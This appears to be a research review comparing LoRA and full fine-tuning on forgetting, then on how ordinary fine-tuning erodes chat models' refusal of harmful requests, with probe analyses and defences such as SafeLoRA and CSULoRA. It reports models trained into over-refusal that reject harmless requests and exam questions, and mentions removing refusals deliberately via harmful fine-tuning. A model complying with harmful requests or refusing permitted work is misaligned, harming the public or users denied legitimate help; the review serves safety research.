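*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports a very large advantage for LoRA, but the study's learning rate makes that advantage hard to interpret. Pandey trained BERT, an early encoder model, on four language tasks in a row: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Pandey measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on a task between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence.

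| Average of five runs | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 19.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Final accuracy | 64.5% | 59.5% |

The LoRA model forgot almost nothing but was less accurate than the fully fine-tuned model. Pandey used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, although LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. Pandey also applied the adapter only to the query and value matrices.

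The two rows can be used to estimate how much each model learned in the first place. The forgetting figure covers the first three of the four tasks, so adding three-quarters of it to the final accuracy gives the average accuracy just after each task's training, which is about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. A program that always gave the more common answer would also average about 60% on these four tasks, so the LoRA models may have learned very little that they could forget.

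The same problem affects Pandey's explanation for the result. When he froze different shares of the model, forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen. He takes this as evidence that freezing preserves features shared by all the tasks. But a mostly frozen model trained at a low learning rate may also have learned less, and so had less to forget.

### Intruder dimensions

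LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weight matrices in different ways, as well as by different amounts. The difference is visible in the singular value decomposition, which PiSSA and MiLoRA use to choose their starting points. It splits a matrix into pieces, each with an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors, and a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix acts along them.

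*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared these directions before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions. LoRA also added strong new directions, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the old ones. A direction is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

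A direction can have low similarity to every old singular vector even though those vectors span the whole space. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, for example, a direction with equal components along all 4,096 singular vectors has a similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, to each.

LoRA makes such intruders more likely because its correction has a low rank. Suppose training changes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by a total size of 10, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A rank-1 correction has only one piece, so that piece has a singular value of 10. If the original matrix's largest singular value is 8, the new piece will probably dominate. Full fine-tuning can spread the same change evenly over 4,096 pieces, each with a singular value of about 0.16, which is too small to stand out.

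Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in the LoRA versions of Llama-2-7B that Biderman and colleagues had trained, at ranks up to 256. A rank-2,048 model trained on mathematics had none among its strongest directions, and fully fine-tuned models almost never had any there. When the scaling parameter α stayed at 8 instead of rising with the rank, even models with very high ranks had intruders and forgot much more, with equal accuracy on the new task.

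They also trained RoBERTa, another encoder, with LoRA at several learning rates. Higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, but it didn't predict accuracy on the new task. At the highest rates, the LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model.

This correlation alone can't show that intruders cause forgetting, because a high learning rate could cause both. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore edited the trained models. In each weight matrix, they took the strongest intruder, with singular value $\sigma_i$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_i$, and changed its strength:

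$$W_{\text{edited}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. For a rank-256 Llama model trained on mathematics questions, reducing the strongest intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. For RoBERTa trained to recognise duplicate questions, reducing them to 70% also removed a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy.

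Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting. As a control, weakening original directions with similar singular values also increased it, so the benefit came from shrinking the intruders in particular. Much of the forgetting still remained in these examples, so other changes to the weights must contribute. Shrinking the intruders was also gentler than the edit by Li and colleagues, who restored whole groups of original directions and sometimes ruined performance on the new task.

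### When LoRA's protection fails

Intruders can accumulate if a developer repeatedly trains an adapter, merges it and starts another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in this way. After each task, they tested the model on every task with a small, retrained output layer, so the scores reflected changes in the body of the model. LoRA and full fine-tuning started equal on the first task, but LoRA then lost performance much faster at every rank. The lowest ranks, which had the most intruders, lost the most.

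This result is the opposite of Pandey's, although both studies trained encoders on a series of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues merged each adapter before starting the next, and their LoRA models had learned the first task as well as the fully fine-tuned ones. They recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task, so that training on the sixth task can't affect the adapter for the first.

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni et al., 2026) studies a case simple enough to solve mathematically. A small network, with all its first-layer weights trainable, first learns to imitate a "teacher" network. It then learns to imitate a second teacher, either with those weights still trainable or with them frozen and a LoRA adapter trained instead.

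How much LoRA forgets compared with full fine-tuning depends on how long the network has trained on the first task. Early in that training, its hidden units respond to mixtures of the first teacher's features. If the second task starts at this point, LoRA interferes less with the first task than full fine-tuning does. With much longer training, each unit comes to match a particular feature. LoRA then reuses these units for the second task and forgets as much as full fine-tuning. Freezing the original weights doesn't prevent this, because the adapter can still change the units' output.

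The theory also predicts that a higher rank helps with the second task only until the adapter can represent all of the second teacher's features, while forgetting keeps growing as the rank increases further. Forgetting is worst for moderately similar tasks, because unrelated tasks barely interfere and nearly identical ones can share features.

The prediction about rank matches Biderman and colleagues' results, but Liu and colleagues found better trade-offs at higher ranks, and Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the worst losses at the lowest ranks. So rank doesn't have one consistent effect on forgetting. Marchetta and colleagues found the predicted ordering of the methods in two image classifiers but warn against applying the theory's numbers to large networks. It is also unclear whether a language model after pre-training counts as specialised in their sense, so the theory doesn't show how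 much protection LoRA gives it.

### RL and supervised fine-tuning

The training objective may affect forgetting regardless of which weights the method updates. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) argued that RL causes less forgetting than SFT because it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. SFT is off-policy, so the model trains on answers from elsewhere that it might never have written. RL mostly shifts probability between answers the model already gives, while SFT can force the model towards an unfamiliar style as well as the right content.

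*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) works through this argument for a very simple classifier. If "yes" and "correct" are both right answers to a question but every training example uses "correct", SFT also teaches the model to prefer that word. This extra change can shift the boundary between the questions it answers yes and those it answers no. RL rewards both words equally, so it doesn't require the model to favour one. In this simple classifier, SFT can therefore cause forgetting even when every training example is right.

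Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, question whether this explains the forgetting that others observed. They repeated several of the published experiments and looked for settings that taught the new task and preserved old abilities. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, then tested earlier abilities such as coding and general knowledge. Using a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size reduced the tool-use score by 1.03 percentage points, or about one question on the 97-question test, and preserved 9.27 points on the earlier abilities.

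Another group had reported that SFT caused severe forgetting in Llama-3.1-8B when the model was trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With different settings, SFT matched the MMLU score of GRPO, a common RL method, with essentially no loss of other abilities. Smaller batches help when the learning rate is low because they allow more training steps in the same number of passes over the data.

Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method from Shenfeld's group that learns from written examples without needing a score. The model writes its own answer $\hat{y}$ to a question $x$. A second copy of the model, the teacher, also sees the example answer $y^*$ and gives its own probability for each next token. Training brings the model closer to the teacher by minimising

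$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the model's own.

SDFT preserved old abilities over a wider range of settings than SFT did. But when Joshi and colleagues chose SDFT's settings only for the new task, the model could also lose a lot of old ability for a small gain. When they chose settings by adding the change on the new task to the change on the old ones, SFT was competitive with SDFT. When they trained a model on science questions and then on tool use, well-tuned SFT preserved the science skill about as well as SDFT did.

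On-policy training therefore wasn't necessary to avoid severe forgetting in these experiments. It may still be safer for a developer who can't test many settings or doesn't know which old abilities to check.

### What one full fine-tuning RL run lost

On-policy training isn't sufficient either. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes using RL on mathematics problems to train Qwen3 models, which can write out long reasoning in a "thinking" mode before they answer. The test was AIME, a mathematics competition, in that mode:

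| Model and training | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 14B, before this training | 45.8% |
| 14B, RL with full fine-tuning, 200 steps | 22.2% |
| 14B, RL with LoRA on a 4-bit base, 100 steps | 46.7% |
| 14B, distillation, 200 steps | 47.5% |

Distillation here means learning from a teacher model's token probabilities. Each figure averages three or four random seeds, and the drop after full fine-tuning is far larger than the variation between seeds. The model improved on the mathematics problems it trained on, but its thinking-mode score on harder competition problems fell by half.

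Verma found that no weight in either the full fine-tuning run or a LoRA run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its matrix. A large loss of ability can therefore come from very small changes spread across the model.

Verma also reports that LoRA changed the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning, relative to their original size. But the LoRA model had 32B parameters and was trained for 100 steps, while the fully fine-tuned model had 14B and was trained for 200, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the method. The AIME comparison at 14B is better matched, though the models still differ in the number of training steps and the precision of the base model.

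Verma's explanation is that thinking mode depends on the embedding table and the output layer, which full fine-tuning changed and the LoRA run did not. No experiment tested this by freezing them during full fine-tuning. They also changed less than the rest of the model. Relative to their original sizes, the embedding table changed about a quarter as much as the MLP matrices, and the output layer less than half as much. Damage elsewhere in the model, or a learning rate that was too high for full fine-tuning, could explain the loss equally well.

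### Protecting old abilities directly

Replay can also protect old abilities, without relying on LoRA's low rank, by mixing data that represent those abilities into the new training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that in the English-to-Spanish experiments, replay prevented the forgetting that a high learning rate otherwise caused, so the model could train at that rate and reach its target in fewer steps.

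Another approach is to penalise harmful changes. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, estimate how sharply the loss on old data curves for each LoRA parameter. In the simplest version of their method, LaLoRA, they measure this by squaring the parameter's gradients on a small sample of such data. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the loss:

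$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(\phi_i - \phi_{i,0})^2$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a LoRA parameter, $\phi_{i,0}$ its starting value and $h_i$ its estimated curvature. Each term has the same form as the earlier estimate of damage, so changing a parameter adds little to the penalty where the old loss is flat and a lot where it is steeply curved. Raising λ preserves more of the model's old knowledge but limits how much it learns from the new data. Sliwa and colleagues trained a Llama model on mathematics and got a better trade-off than with other ways of protecting old knowledge in LoRA, including MiLoRA's choice of starting point. The method doesn't need the original pre-training data, which developers rarely have, but it does need a sample that represents the abilities they want to keep.

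## Refusal of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also cause a chat model to lose its ability to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data are harmless. In a comparison on two models, full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did. The comparison used the same data and number of training steps for both methods but didn't control for how much the models learned, so it doesn't show whether LoRA itself protects refusal.

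### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch (one pass over the data) on Alpaca and on Dolly, another set of everyday instructions and answers. They followed the official settings for the model. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, where they could choose only the number of epochs. GPT-4 then graded the answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. This table gives the share of answers with the worst grade:

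| Training data | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |

A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, while more epochs didn't necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless. The loss of refusals here was unintended, but people can also remove them on purpose by fine-tuning on harmful examples.

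### Instruction data and task data

Cao and colleagues' bank-robbery example comes from a much larger experiment on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They made 120 of these versions by training all eight models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They made the other 18 by fully fine-tuning two of the models on three of the datasets.

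Three of the datasets contain instructions with answers: Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which covers programming. The other two each cover a single task: school arithmetic in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA. The table shows harmful compliance before and after LoRA training, with the range over datasets and seeds:

| Model | Before | After instruction data | After task data |
|---|---|---|---|
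| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 1.7–5.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

Fine-tuning on instruction data raised compliance with harmful requests in every run. Task data left it nearly unchanged, except in OLMo-2-13B, where fine-tuning on GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points.

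Among the LoRA runs, Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca varied most between random seeds. Its three runs ended at 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%, a range of 26 points. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either a modest or a severe loss of refusal.

The divide between instruction and task data doesn't always hold. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the same Llama model kept refusing after training on the same data. Different training settings or refusal tests could explain the disagreement.

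### Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA

Cao and colleagues used both methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. These are the ranges over three seeds:

| Harmful compliance | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 34.4–59.0% | 73.6–83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 34.0–57.6% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Code-Alpaca | 35.8–42.7% | 77.4–79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 24.7–26.4% | 44.4–52.8% |
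| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 24.7–32.3% | 40.6–49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Code-Alpaca | 23.3–33.7% | 54.5–70.8% |

Across the three datasets, Llama complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Qwen complied with 23% to 34% after LoRA and 41% to 71% after full fine-tuning. The ranges for the two methods overlap in only one row of the table, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the difference.

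Labelling errors don't explain the gap either. The first labelling model's figures for Llama average 44% for LoRA and 76% for full fine-tuning, and the second's are almost the same, at 43% and 75%. The two labelling models did agree on fewer of the fully fine-tuned models' answers (93.3%, against 98.7% for LoRA), because those answers were less fluent.

The harder problem is that the two methods may not have trained the models to the same extent. Both used the same data, 200 steps and batches of 8 examples. But Cao and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, and Thinking Machines found that such adapters learn less than those on the MLP. The learning rates were 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, which follows the tenfold rule, but Cao and colleagues didn't search for the best rate for either method. For Alderete and colleagues' prompt classifier, such a search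 closed the gap between the two methods.

Cao and colleagues also did not report how well each model had learned the instruction data. They did measure how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal vector at the end of a request, and full fine-tuning moved it further than LoRA did. For Llama, full fine-tuning moved the vector by 1.0 to 1.5 times the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, while LoRA moved it by 0.6 to 0.7 times that distance on the same datasets. LoRA may therefore have preserved refusal better only because it changed the model less overall.

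In 22 LoRA runs that weakened refusal, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. The increase appeared to level off well below that of full fine-tuning, but the learning rate was also falling towards zero, which would flatten the curve in any case. These runs therefore don't show whether LoRA would have caught up with more steps.

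The result is good evidence about two common recipes, but comparing the methods themselves would require a controlled experiment, most importantly one in which the models had learned the new data equally well. QLoRA would need its own runs, because rounding the weights can by itself change whether a model refuses a request.

### The model still recognises harmful requests

A model that stops refusing harmful requests might no longer represent them as harmful, or it might still do so and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish these cases. Each probe is a simple classifier that scores harmfulness as a weighted sum of the entries in the model's internal vector at one token. They trained the probes on each original chat model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

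They read the vectors at two places, the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer. At each place, they measured how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

Here the two $\mu$ terms are the average scores and $\sigma$ is the typical spread around them. If the averages are 6 and 0 and the spread is 1, $d'$ is 6. If fine-tuning lowers the first average to 3 and changes nothing else, $d'$ falls to 3 and the model keeps half of its original separation.

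| Median share of the original separation kept | Refusal weakened (84 models) | Refusal kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

A model counts as weakened here if its compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. At the end of the request, the original probe worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models' representations of harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests had not moved.

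Individual requests show the same link. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, the bank-robbery request scored 1.02 in the original Llama model, measured just before the answer. It scored 0.52 after Alpaca training and 1.01 after GSM8K training. The score for a request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 after Alpaca training, and the model complied. The score for a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model still refused.

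So the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it acts on the distinction less when it starts to answer. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also seem to weaken refusal in the same way, but to different degrees. Llama kept 0.23 to 0.26 of the separation just before the answer after full fine-tuning on instruction data, and 0.27 to 0.34 after LoRA.

Other work is consistent with these findings. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content whichever fine-tuning method is used, which suggests that fine-tuning shifts refusal behaviour without erasing it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists explanations from earlier research, including that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. If so, one would expect the damage to come from a change just before the first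 token.

The probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the drift might accompany the loss of refusal without causing it. Some of the change just before the answer is also general, since a probe for whether a request was long or short lost separation there too, though that loss followed refusal much less closely. When Cao and colleagues tried requests from sources not used to train the probes, models with weakened refusal kept only 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

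The conclusions about behaviour also don't cover models that reason before they answer. Cao and colleagues tried one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but it almost stopped writing out its reasoning after training on instruction data, so its answers before and after training were not comparable.

### Better training settings reduce the damage

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of refusals to poor training settings. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly in the usual way, 15.96% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each update. The best settings reduced unsafe answers to 4.62%.

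Kim and colleagues trained for more epochs at the gentler settings to make up for slower learning, and the models kept similar scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. This is a useful control, but MT-Bench doesn't measure how closely a model has learned to imitate Dolly. The safety measure is also crude, because it counts an answer as safe if it contains any of a list of refusal phrases.

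They reduced unsafe answers further, to about 3%, by averaging the weights over the course of training:

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after step $t$, $\bar{\theta}_t$ is the running average and η is a constant between 0 and 1 (not the learning rate). Suppose η is 0.9 and a weight jumps from 0 to 1 at the first step and stays there. The average is then 0.1 after one step and 0.65 after ten. The averaged weights lag behind the trained ones, so the averaged model stays closer to the original.

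Small batches may explain part of the high compliance after full fine-tuning in the comparison with LoRA. Cao and colleagues used batches of 8, while the official recipe that Qi and colleagues followed for Llama 2 used 128 at the same learning rate. Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both associate small batches, among other settings, with weaker refusal. However, LoRA used the same batch size as full fine-tuning, and nobody varied it for both methods.

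The dataset mattered at least as much as the settings. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on ORCA, another instruction dataset:

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 3.88 | 15.96% |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| ORCA | 15,000 | 4.83 | 0.0% |
| ORCA | 50,000 | 5.04 | 0.19% |

Fine-tuning on instruction data therefore doesn't always weaken refusal. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembled safety training data more than the other two datasets did, but the similarity was so low for all three that they doubted it could explain the difference.

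### Studies with no consistent loss of refusal

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, found no consistent effect across 235 models. They fine-tuned four chat models on conversation data with LoRA and three other parameter-efficient methods, then tested them on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests. The share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, but the change was not statistically significant.

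The results behind this average varied by method and starting model. LoRA and IA3, which trains a few vectors that rescale the model's internal activations, tended to preserve or improve safety. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which train extra vectors that go in front of the input, more often reduced it. Only Gemma-7B became significantly less safe on average. Mistral-7B, which gave safe answers to just 55% of the requests before fine-tuning, became much safer in some cases and much less safe in others.

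A difference in learning rate may explain why LoRA did so little harm here and so much in Cao and colleagues' runs. Four of the six training setups used 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of Cao and colleagues' rate for LoRA. But the other two used 10⁻³, and Taraghi and colleagues found only small differences between the rates. That comparison excluded 29 models that failed to run properly or could no longer hold a conversation, and the failures to run occurred mainly with high rates or particular combinations of method and dataset. Another possible explanation is that the conversation datasets were as harmless to refusal as ORCA was.

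Taraghi and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, so their results can't be used to compare it with LoRA. They note that Qi and colleagues had found that some parameter-efficient methods may be more disruptive than full fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues later saw the opposite with LoRA.

The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA for five epochs and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each epoch. The share of harmful answers generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. For both 8B models, it ended close to where it had started, while accuracy on the new task kept improving. Only the 1B Llama model became more harmful on average.

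Cao and colleagues trained on 1,600 examples, about an eighth of one epoch of the Alpaca set that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, so they may have measured refusal near its lowest point. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why refusal recovers. The two groups also adapted different layers and judged harm differently.

Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. After training on ARC, where the correct response is a single letter, Qwen models sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. By its labels, the most accurate Qwen3-8B model trained on ARC gave harmful answers to 35.8% of the prompts, compared with 6.8% for the original model. Cao and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their labelling models a separate category for incoherent text.

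The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower harm rate than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts, but a higher one on BeaverTails-Intent. Judging whether an answer was harmful also gave different results from judging whether the model complied. For the 1B Llama model trained on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs, while compliance rose overall.

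### Correcting the adapter

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 refusals to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%. That was still about four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 refusals worked no better than adding 250.

SafeLoRA edits a finished LoRA adapter and needs no extra data or training. It first subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the chat model:

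$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The difference $V$ contains what post-training changed, and SafeLoRA treats its directions as the safe ones. For each matrix, it projects the adapter's correction onto those directions, keeping only the part that lies along them. If the correction is (3, 4) and the safe direction is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0). SafeLoRA replaces the correction with its projection in matrices where the two differ by more than a set threshold.

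Post-training teaches much besides refusal, so $V$ is only a rough guide to safety, and useful learning may lie outside it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the cost. Each cell in this table gives accuracy on the new task, then the share of harmful answers:

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, safest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
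| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

SafeLoRA halved the harm rate for Llama on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy, and improved both harm rate and accuracy for Qwen3-4B. On science questions, it lowered accuracy for both 8B models and made Qwen3-8B more harmful. The results in the last column are biased in the method's favour, because the researchers chose the safest version using the same harm scores that they report.

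SaLoRA intervenes during training instead. It adds a fixed safety module meant to preserve the model's internal activations on harmful prompts, and it initialises the adapter with values suited to the task.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, present a softer version of SafeLoRA's projection. Their method derives safe directions from $V$ for both the inputs and the outputs of each matrix. It then splits the adapter's correction into four parts: one that lies along safe directions on both sides, two that do so on one side only, and one that does so on neither. The first part stays as it is, and the method multiplies each of the others by

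$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b / E_{\text{ref}}} \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{both}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

where $E_b$ is the sum of the squared entries in part $b$. Suppose the four parts have sizes 4, 2, 2 and 12 by this measure. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 4 + 0.05 × 20, or 5. The two middle parts shrink to 71% of their original strength and the last to 29%. A part that dominates the correction therefore shrinks most, but none disappears completely.

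Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared the methods on two small models trained to follow detailed formatting instructions. Each cell gives the score on that task, then the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6%, 2.7% | 76.5%, 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0%, 60.6% | 84.4%, 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9%, 62.1% | 85.1%, 4.0% |
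| SaLoRA | 81.6%, 40.6% | 85.0%, 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2%, 1.7% | 85.8%, 1.4% |

CSULoRA restored refusal in both models and kept more than half of the task gain on Llama and all of it on Gemma. SafeLoRA worked on only one of the models, and SaLoRA helped somewhat on Llama but not on Gemma. These differences are consistent with the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and earlier safety training.

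However, one in 20 training examples in the experiment was unsafe, because Marchenko Breneur and colleagues had found that harmless data weakened refusal only inconsistently. They ran each method with one random seed and detected refusals by matching phrases, so an incoherent reply would count as a failure to refuse. They also used SafeLoRA's default threshold without tuning it for these models. CSULoRA's large advantage still needs to be tested on entirely harmless data and with repeated runs.

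### Training refusal through LoRA

LoRA can also add refusals to a model. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data, and with full fine-tuning on a mixture that added 12,000 general instructions. This table shows the results of SFT. Jailbreak success is the share of attacks in the WildJailbreak test that got a harmful answer:

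| | Jailbreak success | MMLU (knowledge) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 16.25% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
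| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 56.70% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.00% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 29.35% | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.15% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

LoRA had the best balance on all three models. It prevented most jailbreaks and largely preserved general ability without any general training data, though Mistral lost over 3 points on MMLU and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.55 to 6.20.

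After full fine-tuning on safety data alone, Llama and Mistral scored 9% and 6% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. They had probably begun to refuse the exam questions. Mou and colleagues inspected the answers and found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. The low scores are a real failure, but they don't show that the models had lost the knowledge.

This comparison has the same weakness as Cao and colleagues'. Full fine-tuning on safety data reduced jailbreak success more than LoRA did on every model, so it had trained refusal more strongly, and on two models far too strongly. Mou and colleagues report one result for each method and dataset. A lower learning rate or stopping earlier might have given full fine-tuning a balance similar to LoRA's, just as lower rates reduced its forgetting in other experiments.

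Mou and colleagues' explanation is that LoRA learns refusal in directions nearly perpendicular to those the original matrices use most, so the new directions interfere little with the old ones. They found the directions closer to perpendicular for safety data than for code or finance data. But Shuttleworth and colleagues linked forgetting to strong new directions that resemble none of the old ones, so being perpendicular can't be enough to protect old abilities, and the size of the change must matter too.

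Developers usually have to repeat safety training as people discover new jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues simulated this by dividing jailbreak types into three groups and training on them one after another with LoRA. The jailbreak success rate fell from 40.05% to 14.55% for Qwen and from 18.30% to 1.50% for Llama, and MMLU fell by less than a point in both. After three rounds of full fine-tuning, the success rate was 21.35% for Qwen and 8.65% for Llama, and Llama's MMLU score fell by almost 10 points. However, the full fine-tuning runs used DPO, while the LoRA runs used SFT. In the single-round tests, SFT prevented more jailbreaks than DPO when both used LoRA, so the training objective could account for much of LoRA's advantage.

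## Broad misbehaviour from narrow training data

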